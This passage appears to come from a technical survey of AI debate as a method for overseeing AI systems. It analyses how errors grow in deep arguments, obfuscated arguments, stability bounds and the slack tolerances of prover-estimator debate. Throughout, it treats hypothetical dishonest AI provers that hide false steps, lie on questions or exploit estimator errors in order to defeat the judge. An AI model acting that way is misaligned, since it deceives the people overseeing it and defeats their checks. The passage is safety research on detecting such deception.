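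All this also requires questions with known answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives the correct answer to the model that writes false proofs, so the model doesn't have to solve the problem to avoid the truth. In debate, a developer could plant lies in easier questions so that the critic keeps practicing, but would still have to check whether the skill carries over to the hard ones.

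### Small errors and wrong verdicts

If a debater plays nearly as well as possible at every position, and not just on average, simple bounds limit the effect of errors. Suppose first that the judge's payoff at each leaf is off by at most δ. Backward induction carries these payoffs up the tree by taking the largest value at each of the prover's moves and the smallest at each of the critic's. Neither step makes the error larger, so the value of the whole debate is off by at most δ, however long the debate is.

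Mistakes in choosing moves add up. Suppose that at each of its d moves, a debater picks a statement whose minimax value is within δ of the best. Each choice loses at most δ, and the opponent's moves cannot lower the minimax value, so the debater gets at least the value of the game minus dδ. With ten moves and a δ of 0.01, it loses at most 0.1 against any opponent. The opening answer is also a move, so this condition rules out opening with a lie that lowers the value of the game by more than δ, much as a separate error allowance for each question would.

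Win-or-lose verdicts behave worse, because even a rare error is as large as possible. Suppose a debater has ten possible replies, all losing, and the judge has an independent 1% chance of mistaking each one for a winning reply. The chance that at least one reply looks like a winner is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. With a hundred replies it is 63%. Once the critic has refuted a lie, the prover is supposed to have only losing replies left, but there are a great many ways to phrase a reply.

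*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) calculates how looking one move ahead changes the error rate for a player with two moves. If an evaluation is wrong 10% of the time, looking one move ahead misjudges the position 1% of the time when both moves win, 9% when only one does, and 19% when both lose. The error grows only when every move loses. Any nontrivial game contains such positions, since otherwise the player to move could always win.

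When these errors accumulate over many levels, thinking further ahead can lead to worse decisions. This effect is called game-tree pathology, and Dana Nau and Donald Beal discovered it independently in the early 1980s. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, demonstrated it in a game invented by Judea Pearl. The players start with a board of random ones and zeros. They take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half, one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally, until a single square is left. If that square is a one, the player who moved last wins. Nau's program judged unfinished boards by counting the ones, a method that becomes much more accurate near the end of the game. Searching deeper generally helped in short games, but in longer games it increasingly made the choice of move worse, unless the search came close to the end. *Minimax Pathology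 and Real Number Minimax Model* reports that in a simplified win-or-lose model, the error at the top of the tree approaches 50%, the same as a coin toss, as the depth grows.

Deeper search made chess programs much stronger, so ordinary games must have some property that prevents the pathology. The most widely accepted explanation is that neighbouring positions in chess usually have similar values, whereas the values of squares in Pearl's game are independent. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* adds that when each move changes a graded value only a little, positions deep in the tree are often clearly won or lost, so programs seldom misjudge them. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) found that the pathology disappeared when a program could recognize wins at various depths, not only at the bottom of the tree.

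The protection is incomplete. Zuckerman and colleagues cite earlier work that found local pathology in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in chess endgames, and throughout the African board game Kalah when players had enough moves to choose from. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, extended the result to the sampling-based search behind AlphaGo. They proved that such a search can get worse with more effort, even when it evaluates each position perfectly, if every wrong move in a winning position loses the game and the search spends enough of its effort on exploration. In 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed who was winning.

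For debate, this favours graded payoffs and arguments in which a single statement shifts the case only slightly. A proof that fails if any step is false is closer to Pearl's game, and judging errors can also grow as they pass up a chain of subclaims. Zuckerman and colleagues partly address this by estimating the error along with the value and trusting the shallower judgment wherever looking further would increase the error. In Pearl's game with eleven moves, this led to over 20% more correct decisions than ordinary search at a depth of seven. However, their calculation assumes that errors are independent, and a judge who falls for one version of a bad argument will probably fall for the next.

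### Debates that end too soon

A debate between perfect players can still give a wrong answer if it ends before they have made their case. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, define debate error as the distance between the true answer and the debate's answer, and calculate it for a simple model called the feature debate.

In this model, the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for a number that depends on some of these features. Both debaters know all the features, and each proposes an answer. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. They cannot lie about the values, because the judge could check them. The judge starts with correct beliefs about how likely each possible world is, updates them on what the debaters reveal, and ends with an estimate. A debater scores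 higher when its own answer is closer to this estimate and when the other debater's answer is farther from it.

If each debater can reveal N features and the answer depends on at most N, the debate error is zero, because either debater can reveal all the relevant ones. With N + 1 relevant features, the error can be 1, the largest possible. Suppose the question is whether six statements are all true, and each debater may reveal five. All six are true, but the judge considers this so unlikely that its estimate stays at zero unless all six are revealed. The honest debater can reveal only five, and the opponent uses its turns on irrelevant features.

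Debate does badly on a parity question whichever statements are true. If the question is whether an odd number of the six statements are true, and each is as likely to be true as false, the judge learns nothing from seeing five of them. The judge's estimate stays at one half, which is also the best answer for both debaters, and the error is one half. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an apparent problem with the honest case, which the honest debater must use one or more turns to explain away.

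The error shrinks when no single feature can overturn the rest. If the features are independent pieces of evidence for or against a claim, their effects on the judge's log-odds add up. Each debater reveals its strongest evidence, and the remaining error depends on the difference between the evidence the two sides have not revealed. Kovařík and Carey consider arguments that reveal one binary digit of a feature at a time, for questions in which each successive feature matters at most half as much as the one before. After N rounds, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L measures how strongly the answer can depend on the features overall and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With L = 1, this bound is about 0.03 after 25 rounds and 0.001 after 100.

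They suggest checking whether it matters who speaks last. If changing the order makes a large difference to the payoffs, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. A small difference is less reassuring. In the parity example, the estimate stays at one half whoever speaks last, so this check would not detect the problem.

Debate error is defined for optimal play, but the model also shows how much some kinds of slack would add to it. The optimal answers form a range. Its lower end is the judge's estimate when the debater pushing for a low number speaks last, and its upper end is the estimate when the other debater does. Both ends are minimax values, so if the judge's final estimates are off by at most δ, each end moves by at most δ. Kovařík and Carey's payoff formula implies that an answer a distance x outside the range reduces its debater's payoff by x/2 if both sides argue optimally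 afterwards. With a slack of 0.01, a debater's answers can therefore fall outside the range by at most 0.02 on average.

Kovařík and Carey left imperfect arguing to future work. They expected it to produce new kinds of fallacies and to let stronger debaters win from the weaker side of a question. They also thought a losing debater might complicate the debate on purpose, as people do in Go, hoping the opponent will make a mistake. To study this, they proposed giving two debaters the same algorithm but different amounts of computing power.

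## How do small mistakes grow in a deep argument?

A losing debater can complicate a debate by making the argument deeper, which also gives an honest debater more chances to make mistakes. The damage from a small mistake depends on how many parts of the argument must fail before the conclusion fails.

### Recursive debate

In recursive debate, the prover supports a claim with q subclaims. The debaters pursue one of them, which the prover supports with q further subclaims, and so on. After d rounds, the remaining claim is narrow enough for a person to judge, and that judgment decides the last round.

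Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. The critic says one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The prover traces through the function, the critic disputes the step that calls a library, and the prover cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

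In the physics debates between people, each argument had two to four claims and at most 250 characters. Each side could object to the other's claims. The next round dealt with one disputed objection, and the winner of the final round won the debate. Barnes and colleagues had no settled rule for choosing the objection, so to be conservative they let the dishonest debater choose it.

Any computation can be halved repeatedly, like the range of numbers in the prime-counting debate. For a program that ran for a million steps, 20 halvings leave a single step. A full tree with q branches at each node and depth d has q^d leaves, here 2²⁰ or about a million, and the debate visits one of them.

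### Accidental slips and hidden flaws

Suppose an honest debater makes a mistake at each level with probability δ, the mistakes are independent, and any mistake loses the debate. The debater then gets through d levels without a mistake with probability (1 − δ)^d.

A dishonest prover can hide a single false claim at one of the q^d leaves, and a critic choosing at random finds it with probability 1/q^d.

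| Depth | No slip, δ = 1% | No slip, δ = 5% | Random critic finds the flaw, q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 94% | 74% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 1 in 10 billion |

Honest debaters' chances of winning fall slowly with depth because they only have to defend one path. The table slightly overstates those chances, since it allows only one chance to slip per level. If the prover could slip on any of the ten subclaims at each of three levels, and the critic always spotted the slip, the prover would have 30 chances to slip and would avoid them all 74% of the time. If it had to write out all 1,000 leaves, it would finish without a slip about once in 23,000 attempts.

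The critic's chance of finding the flaw depends on how well it can tell which branch is faulty. A critic that recognizes the faulty branch 90% of the time at each level still finds the flaw in 35% of ten-level debates. If the argument is obfuscated, the critic cannot recognize the faulty branch and has to guess.

The reward gap is then as small as the critic's chance of success. To limit lies to 10% of questions in an argument six levels deep, the debaters would have to earn rewards within 0.00000005 of what their best play would earn.

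### How language models' slips accumulate

The formula (1 − δ)^d assumes that slips are independent, equally likely at every step and never corrected. Researchers have tested these assumptions on language models doing long tasks. The models had no opponent, so the results are evidence only about accidental slips.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps a model can complete at a given accuracy. A model with accuracy p per step has probability s of completing about ln s / ln p steps. It has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy can make a model useful for much longer tasks.

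They then gave models a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when answering without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the team varied the share of errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors it contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. GPT-5 with reasoning could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. In a debate between models that don't reason before answering, one mistake would make the next more likely, and the formula would be too optimistic.

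Broader tests give mixed results. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether agents fail at a constant rate, which would mean that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. It finds the data suggestive but not conclusive. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) analyzed 23,392 attempts by ten models. Average success fell from 76% on short tasks to 51% on long ones. For some weaker models, it fell faster than it would if mistakes were independent. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22% of long tasks, compared with a predicted 33%. But the average did not fall further on very long tasks, where three of the strongest models still succeeded at least 79% of the time.

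*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the independence of errors is a useful starting assumption but not an established law. It finds that long runs tend either to go well or go badly off course, and nobody can yet reliably predict which.

How much small mistakes grow depends largely on whether anyone catches the first one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 2,518 recorded runs, agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from the first one. In the paper's model, long-run success depends mainly on how often agents detect and repair mistakes. Debate adds a critic to detect them, but critics are also less accurate on long records. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy at judging individual steps was 4 to 13 percentage points lower in the longest quarter of the records, and their accuracy at finding the first error was 11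 to 22 points lower.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

Barnes and Christiano concluded from the physics debates that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would expose it when it is wrong. The argument must be either small or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong.

Two of the trees of honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano describe already had about 30 nodes with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' largest disagreement at a leaf was whether a claim was about 100% or 96% certain. Even this small difference matters in a large tree, because a conclusion that needs thirty independent claims, each 96% certain, has only a 29% chance of being true. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

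Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this fragility as a number, ρ, which is lower for more robust arguments. A step of an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. This must hold even if the errors tend to occur together.

Take a conclusion that holds only if all ten of its subclaims hold. Suppose that 10% of the time exactly one subclaim is false, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten. Each subclaim is then wrong only 1% of the time, but the conclusion is wrong 10% of the time, so ρ is 10. In general, a conjunction of q subclaims has ρ = q.

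Li and colleagues contrast this with a majority vote. Suppose a claim about statistics counts as established if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. There are 90 papers, and the prover says that 60 of them qualify. If the conclusion is false, the prover must be wrong about at least 15 of those 60. In the worst case, it is wrong about a random 15 of them 4% of the time and about none the rest of the time. It is then wrong about each paper 1% of the time and about the conclusion 4% of the time, so ρ is 4.

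If each of the 60 papers had an independent 1% chance of error, 15 or more would have errors less than once in a quadrillion cases. The original 2025 definition of stability limited the chance of an error in each subclaim given the answers to earlier subclaims, which rules out errors that come in large groups. This led to a mistake in the main theorem of prover-estimator debate. The corrected version of July 2026 limits each subclaim's overall chance of error instead.

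Under the corrected definition, the smallest ρ for which the step is stable equals its fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if changing all of their answers would reverse the conclusion. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that the sensitive blocks can have when every weight is at least zero and the blocks containing any one subclaim weigh at most 1 in total.

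A critic can also calculate ρ by weighting the subclaims. It gives each subclaim a nonnegative weight, making the total as small as possible while keeping the weight of every sensitive block at least 1. By a standard theorem on linear programs, this smallest total equals ρ. The false subclaims behind a false conclusion form a sensitive block, so if the critic picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, it has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

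With the 90 papers, each of the 60 that supposedly support the claim gets a weight of 1/15. The weights total 4, so the critic picks a bad paper at least a quarter of the time. Suppose the conclusion also depends on a separate premise, such as that the papers measure the right thing. That premise alone is a sensitive block, so it gets a weight of 1, which raises ρ from 4 to 5. The critic should check the premise in one debate out of five, whereas a uniform choice among the 61 claims would check it in only one out of 61.

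The next table gives ρ for several kinds of argument, and ρ³ for arguments with three levels of the same kind.

| How the conclusion depends on the subclaims | Fewest errors that overturn it | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten must hold | 1 of 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Majority of 99, with 50 in favor | 1 of 50 | 50 | 125,000 |
| Majority of 90, with 60 in favor | 15 of 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Majority of 90, with all 90 in favor | 45 of 90 | 2 | 8 |
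| Any one of ten is enough, and all ten hold | 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 |

### Growth with depth

Each level can multiply the chance of error by as much as ρ. If every claim at the bottom has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the original claim, d levels up, has at most a probability ρ^d ε. With three levels and a 0.1% chance of error at the bottom, a conclusion built from ten-part conjunctions could be wrong every time, while one built from the 60-of-90 majorities would be wrong at most 6.4% of the time.

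The critic's chance of finding a lie shrinks at the same rate. At each level, it follows a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, so after d levels it reaches a false leaf with probability at least 1/ρ^d. A three-level tree with 90 papers per step has 729,000 leaves, but the critic reaches a false one with probability at least 1/64. To defend a false conclusion, the prover needs at least 15³ = 3,375 false leaves, which are harder to hide than one.

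Errors can grow this fast. Li and colleagues prove that if every step has sensitivity at least ρ and no two leaves contain the same question, the whole tree has sensitivity at least ρ^d.

The shape of an argument therefore affects how much errors grow. In a tree of conjunctions, errors multiply by ρ^d, which equals q^d, the number of leaves, so rearranging the same leaves into a wider or shallower tree does not help. With majority votes, width adds very little error. If ρ is 4, a million leaves in two levels of a thousand multiply errors by 16, while six levels of ten multiply them by 4,096. Depth still matters when each step is stable, since five levels at a ρ of 4 multiply errors by 1,024, slightly more than three levels of ten-part conjunctions do.

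### Which arguments are stable

Arguments that pool a lot of evidence tend to be stable. Scientists who combine many studies often drop each one in turn to see whether the conclusion changes, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite this practice as a precedent for requiring stability. In code review, they expect the prover to supply enough tests that the argument for the code does not depend on any single test. Li and colleagues argue that people should distrust any conclusion that relies on fuzzy judgments and would change if one of those judgments changed.

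Proofs usually fail this test, because one false step can invalidate the rest. So do chains of definitions, in which each term depends on the ones before it. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, where Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol, Barnes said that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. She was referring to the original definition, which required errors to shrink at each step. The corrected definition allows errors to grow but still penalizes long conjunctions heavily.

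If the prover writes a proof in a formal language, a program such as Lean can check every line without a debate, so nobody has to guess where a flaw might be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Lean with exposing one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of their own proof. But a person still has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original question, because a valid proof of a different statement wouldn't answer it.

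No one knows whether most other questions have stable arguments. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. She also expected that some things a model knows have no compact, stable argument, and cited Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without seeing translations. She added that stability can be traded against size. The important factor is how quickly the judge gains evidence about who is lying as the debate explores the tree.

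### Making fragile arguments more robust

John von Neumann showed in 1956 how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by duplicating them and taking majority votes. Brown-Cohen and Irving borrow this idea by having the prover support each judgment with several independent pieces of evidence and letting the majority decide.

Voting can stop errors from growing if each piece of evidence is reliable enough. Suppose a conclusion needs ten subclaims, each decided by a majority of three independent pieces of evidence, and each piece is wrong with probability e. The majority is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. If e is 1%, this is 0.03%, and the conclusion is wrong about 0.3% of the time. The error will shrink again at the next level if the prover can find three independent arguments of this kind. If e is above about 3.5%, the error grows instead. At 5%, for example, the conclusion is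 wrong about 7% of the time.

Computer scientists call results of this form threshold theorems. Below a certain error rate, redundancy removes errors faster than the computation adds them. *Computational Complexity Theory*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists similar theorems for natural-language arguments as an open problem.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Voting does not lower ρ, which allows for errors that occur together, and in the example it raises ρ from 10 to 15 because the vote adds another step at which errors can enter. A judge cannot establish independence by examining pieces of evidence one at a time. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* describes sources that share a hidden assumption. If that assumption fails 1% of the time and all the sources fail with it, the majority is wrong 1% of the time,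 however many sources the prover adds. If errors have a correlation of 0.01, an unlimited amount of evidence is worth no more than 100 independent pieces. AISI notes that the biases of human judges are strongly correlated, both over time and between people.

Error-correcting codes provide another kind of redundancy by spreading information out so that any change to the message shows up in many places. If the prover could encode an argument this way, a single flaw would affect many subclaims, and random checks would soon find one of them. In the discussion under the announcement, Irving pointed out that such an algebraic encoding could make any problem look stable. The theorem rules this out by requiring the prover to know the answers to its own subclaims, which it generally would not after the encoding.

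Redundancy already works well for language models when the steps are simple. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. For each move, the system sampled answers from separate model calls, discarded badly formatted ones (which often indicate confused reasoning), and stopped when one answer led by a set number of votes. At 99% accuracy per call, their formula gives a 34% chance of a perfect run with a lead of three votes and a 99% chance with a lead of four.

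Other work supports breaking tasks into small steps. *LEAD* (2026) finds that isolating each step improves reliability more than shortening the text a model reads. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that carried out MD5, an algorithm that turns data into a short code, in 196 dependent steps, with repeated sampling to make the arithmetic reliable. Without correction, a model with 99% accuracy per step would complete such a sequence only 14% of the time.

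These methods work only if the correct answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step, and Meyerson and colleagues also specified the steps in advance. A dishonest prover would not meet the first condition, because it could give the same false answer in every sample, and voting would then select that answer.

### Accidental and deliberate mistakes

AISI expects most practical arguments to contain at least one unstable step. For instance, a debater might interpret a vague question before presenting evidence. If that interpretation is wrong, more evidence won't correct the answer. The theorems for prover-estimator debate assume that both debaters already know how to do such steps correctly, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in natural language.

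However, AISI expects accidental mistakes to do less harm than deliberate ones. It conjectures that a protocol needs less stability to prevent deliberate mistakes than to prevent all mistakes, and it invites researchers to formalize and prove this.

There is some reason to believe the conjecture. A prover that plants a false step knows where it is. Irving says the theory requires the critic to know what the prover knows, which is plausible if the two are copies of the same model. Such a critic could go straight to a planted flaw, even in a long conjunction. Neither debater knows where an accidental slip is, so the judge has to rely on the argument's robustness in that case, but an accidental slip isn't aimed at any particular wrong conclusion.

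Obfuscated arguments make it difficult to say whether a prover is honest, because the prover deliberately defends a false conclusion without knowing which step is false. AISI tentatively suggests calling a prover honest if no simple procedure built from the prover's own abilities can tell its correct arguments from its incorrect ones much better than chance. Under this definition, a prover that makes an undetectable slip is still honest. The prover in the primality example is not, because it knows from the Miller–Rabin test that its conclusion is false.

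## How much slack does prover-estimator debate tolerate?

In prover-estimator debate, the critic is called the estimator, and the prover earns reward by showing that the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims are wrong. When neither debater can locate the flaw in a false argument, the prover can't show that those probabilities are wrong, so it earns almost no reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this keeps nearly all answers correct when the debaters are close enough to equilibrium. For arguments five levels deep, "close enough" can mean within a few millionths of a point.

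These figures come from the corrected version of July 2026. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, the authors added since the 2025 preprint, found and fixed the error in its definition of stability. Their correction also changed the rewards, which changed how much slack the protocol tolerates.

### The rounds of the debate

The prover first answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator then states the probability that the answer is yes, and the protocol draws "yes" with that probability and "no" otherwise. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover receives a small opening reward. If the estimator assigns probability 1 to the correct answer, the prover therefore receives this reward exactly when its answer is right.

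The debate then runs for d rounds, and each round has the same steps:

1. The prover bets that the estimator's latest probability for the current claim is too high or too low, or declines to bet.
2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. The protocol draws one combination from those probabilities and applies a rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, to see whether the current claim comes out true.
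5. If the prover bet "too low", it gains the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false) minus the earlier probability. If it bet "too high", it gains the reverse.
6. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

After the last split, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and that verdict settles the prover's final bet. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover must write its evidence for the subclaim without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor the evidence to the path the debate took.

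The bets before the last one test whether the estimator is consistent. If it first assigns a claim 90% probability and then gives subclaim probabilities that imply 40%, a prover that bet "too high" gains an average of 0.5 times that round's stake.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, where ρ, the stability bound, limits how much errors in subclaims can grow as they pass up to the claim. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the stakes are as follows.

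| Stage | Stake |
|---|---|
| Opening answer | 1/4,096 |
| First split | 1/1,024 |
| Second split | 1/256 |
| Third split | 1/64 |
| Fourth split | 1/16 |
| Fifth split | 1/4 |
| Human check | 1 |

In general, the opening stake is R = 1/ρ^(d+1). It is the only reward that depends directly on whether the prover's answer is right.

### Why an honest prover can win

Suppose an honest prover defends a true claim in a debate with two levels and ρ = 4. The opening stake is 1/64, or about 0.016. A dishonest estimator gives the claim a 20% probability, which cuts the prover's average opening reward to 0.003 and saves the estimator 0.0125. The prover bets "too low" in every round.

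After the first split, the estimator can give the true probabilities for the subclaims. These imply that the claim is certainly true, so the prover wins 0.8 at a stake of 1/16. The estimator can instead stay consistent by understating the subclaims' probabilities too. Since ρ is 4, an error of 0.8 in the claim requires an error of at least 0.8/4 = 0.2 in some subclaim. The prover picks that subclaim, and the estimator faces the same choice again.

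| When the estimator returns to the truth | Error exposed | Stake | Prover's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 0.8 | 1/16 | 0.05 |
| Second split | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.05 |
| Human check | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

At each level, the error shrinks by at most a factor of four while the stake grows by a factor of four, so the estimator can postpone the penalty for its lie but can't reduce it. It saves 0.0125 but loses 0.05, and the prover ends up with about 0.053 instead of 0.016. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add up the gains and losses for any sequence of errors and find that the estimator's best reply to this prover is to be honest.

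The growth in rewards has to match the fragility of the argument. Suppose each step is a conjunction of ten subclaims, so that its true ρ is 10, but the rewards still grow only fourfold. The estimator can spread its error of 0.8 over ten subclaims at 0.08 each, and then over their subclaims at 0.008 each. It loses 0.008 at the human check, which is less than the 0.0125 loss it avoided by lying about the true claim, so it does better by lying.

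The designer therefore fixes ρ in advance, and a prover whose only argument for a true answer is more fragile than ρ allows may lose. The prover needs just one sufficiently stable argument, and training should steer the prover towards it. This is still a real restriction. In the discussion under the announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes wrote that she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post on obfuscated arguments. She had always seen the problem as telling a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol can achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

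An honest prover must also know the answer to every subclaim in its argument, a condition called provability, and recognize which estimate is furthest from the truth. If the prover in the example picks a correctly estimated subclaim after the last split, it earns nothing from the human check and ends with 0.003, a fifth of what it would earn against an honest estimator. AISI lists relaxing this accuracy requirement as an open problem.

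### Why a false claim earns almost nothing

The primality example shows what the estimator does when it can't find the flaw. If the prover divides only the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into 1,000 intervals and claims that each contains no factor of x, exactly one of those claims is false.

The estimator has run the Miller–Rabin test, so it gives the original claim a probability of zero. After the split, it states that exactly one of the 1,000 assertions is false, with each equally likely to be false. This still implies that x is not prime, so the prover can't profit from an inconsistency. Each assertion has a 99.9% probability of being true. If the prover picks one and bets "too low", it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one, for an average of zero. Betting "too high" also averages zero. The prover could average a gain only if it had information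 about where the factor lies.

The proof extends this to every dishonest prover using an existing notion called outcome indistinguishability. It is defined using every simple test that can be built by calling a given prover policy a few times. Each test takes the subclaims, the estimator's probabilities and a list of answers, and returns a score. The estimates are indistinguishable from the truth, to within δ, if replacing the true answers with answers drawn from the estimates changes every test's average score by less than δ. The prover's choice of subclaim and bet amounts to such a test, so the prover can't profit from the estimates by much more than δ.

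Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct these estimates step by step, starting with the same probability for all 2^q combinations of answers. If some test can tell the estimates from the truth, they shift the probabilities to reduce the difference, then look for another test that succeeds. This is a form of online gradient descent, whose average loss has a known limit even if an adversary chooses the loss at every step. Over T steps, the average loss is at most 3√(2^q/T). Since the construction continues only while some test succeeds by at least δ, it must stop within 9 × 2^q/δ² steps. The finished estimator repeats the recorded adjustments, each of which calls the prover's policy, so the number of steps limits the estimator's size.

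Against this estimator, the prover gains less than 2δ per round on average, and in the opening it gains at most δ beyond what its correct answers earn. In the proof, δ is set so that these gains total at most a small number η.

The two results together make up Theorem 6.1. Write L(x) for the correct answer to question x and A(x) for the prover's answer.

- **Completeness.** Some honest prover policy has an expected payoff of at least R against every estimator, however powerful, on each question where its argument is stable and it knows the answers to the subclaims.
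- **Soundness.** For every prover policy A, some estimator of limited size holds the prover's average payoff to at most R × P[A(x) = L(x)] + η.

Soundness requires neither stability nor provability, so a prover can't get around it by making a fragile argument or by choosing subclaims that nobody can answer. But it holds only on average over questions, so on a particular question the estimator may be badly wrong and the prover may profit from a lie.

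### Where the limit of 5ε comes from

Theorem 6.2 uses these guarantees to bound the prover's error in approximate equilibria. Let ε be the error allowance the designer chooses. Suppose the slack α is less than ε/ρ^(d+1), and the provability and stability conditions hold on nearly all questions. Then the prover is wrong on less than a 5ε fraction of questions in every α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover leading.

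Suppose the prover is wrong on a fraction γ. By soundness, some estimator would hold it to (1 − γ)R + η. The actual estimator is within α of its best reply, so

V(A, B) ≤ (1 − γ)R + η + α.

The prover could switch to the honest policy. The proof deducts 2ε from its earnings for questions where provability or stability fails, which leaves at least (1 − 2ε)R. The prover's actual policy is within α of the best available, so

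V(A, B) ≥ (1 − 2ε)R − α.

Putting the two together and dividing by R gives

γ ≤ 2ε + η/R + 2α/R.

The designer sets η = εR, and α is less than εR by assumption, so the three terms are at most 2ε, ε and 2ε, which add up to 5ε. The last term, 2α/R, is the general bound on lying when the reward gap is R. The other two terms would remain even if training reached an exact equilibrium.

The deduction of 2ε is large enough if the honest prover breaks even on the exceptional questions. The prover can always do that by declining every bet on them, but it has to recognize them first. If it bets as usual and loses a full point to the estimator each time, the deduction covers the losses only when such questions make up less than about 2εR of the total. With ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 1%, that is about five questions in a million. The 2025 preprint allowed exceptions on this much stricter scale.

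### The slack in numbers

The next table gives the largest slack for which the theorem applies when ε is 1%, so that the prover is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions.

| Depth | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 in a thousand | 1.6 in ten thousand | 1 in a hundred thousand |
| 5 | 1.6 in ten thousand | 2.4 in a million | 1 in a hundred million |
| 10 | 4.9 in a million | 2.4 in a billion | 1 in ten trillion |

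Missing the target slightly does little harm, because the bound rises in proportion to α. With ρ = 4 and five levels, a slack of 0.00001 gives a bound of about 11%, while a slack of 0.0001 gives about 85%, which is nearly useless. The slack of 0.01 used as an example for simpler games would allow the prover to lie on every question.

These requirements are still far looser than those of the alternatives. If each step depends on 90 papers and has a ρ of 4, a simple recursive debate with a critic that picks subclaims at random has a reward gap of 1/90⁵, or about one in six billion. Prover-estimator debate raises the gap to one in 4,096. In the 2025 preprint, the stakes grew by a factor of 8/ε per round, or 800 when ε is 1%. Its formula would have required a slack below about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ for a five-level debate.

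The reward for being right is very small compared with the stakes of the later rounds. Suppose the estimator's probabilities at the human check are off by 0.1% in a direction the prover can predict. Exploiting this earns the prover 0.001 per debate, about four times the entire opening reward in a five-level debate with ρ = 4. Most of the prover's training signal would then come from the estimator's calibration errors. An honest prover can exploit these errors too, so the errors favour lying only if false answers lead to more of them. That seems likely, because a prover defending a false answer can choose subclaims on which the estimator is weak.

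### The size of the estimator

The soundness theorem bounds the size of the estimator by a constant times

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question and the estimator may call the prover's policy at every step. Since η is ε/ρ^(d+1), the factor 1/η² is about 1.7 × 10¹¹ for five levels with ρ = 4 and ε = 1%, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ for ten.

The factor 2^(3q) comes from writing out a probability for every combination of subclaims. Because of this factor, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require q to stay constant as questions get longer. Even a modest q can require a huge amount of computation. For example, if a claim needs seven of its ten subclaims to be true and eight of them are, ρ is 4. With five levels of such claims, the bound on the estimator's size is about 4.5 × 10²² times the length of the question, ignoring the constant factor. The full tree has only 100,000 leaves,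 so examining all of them would take far less computation than running an estimator of that size.

A deeper tree doesn't reverse this. Each extra level multiplies the number of leaves by q, here 10, and the bound on the estimator by ρ², here 16. The bound can fall below the work required for an exhaustive search only when ρ² is less than q and the tree is deep enough. The argument from 90 papers meets the first condition, but in that case 2^(3q) is about 10⁸¹.

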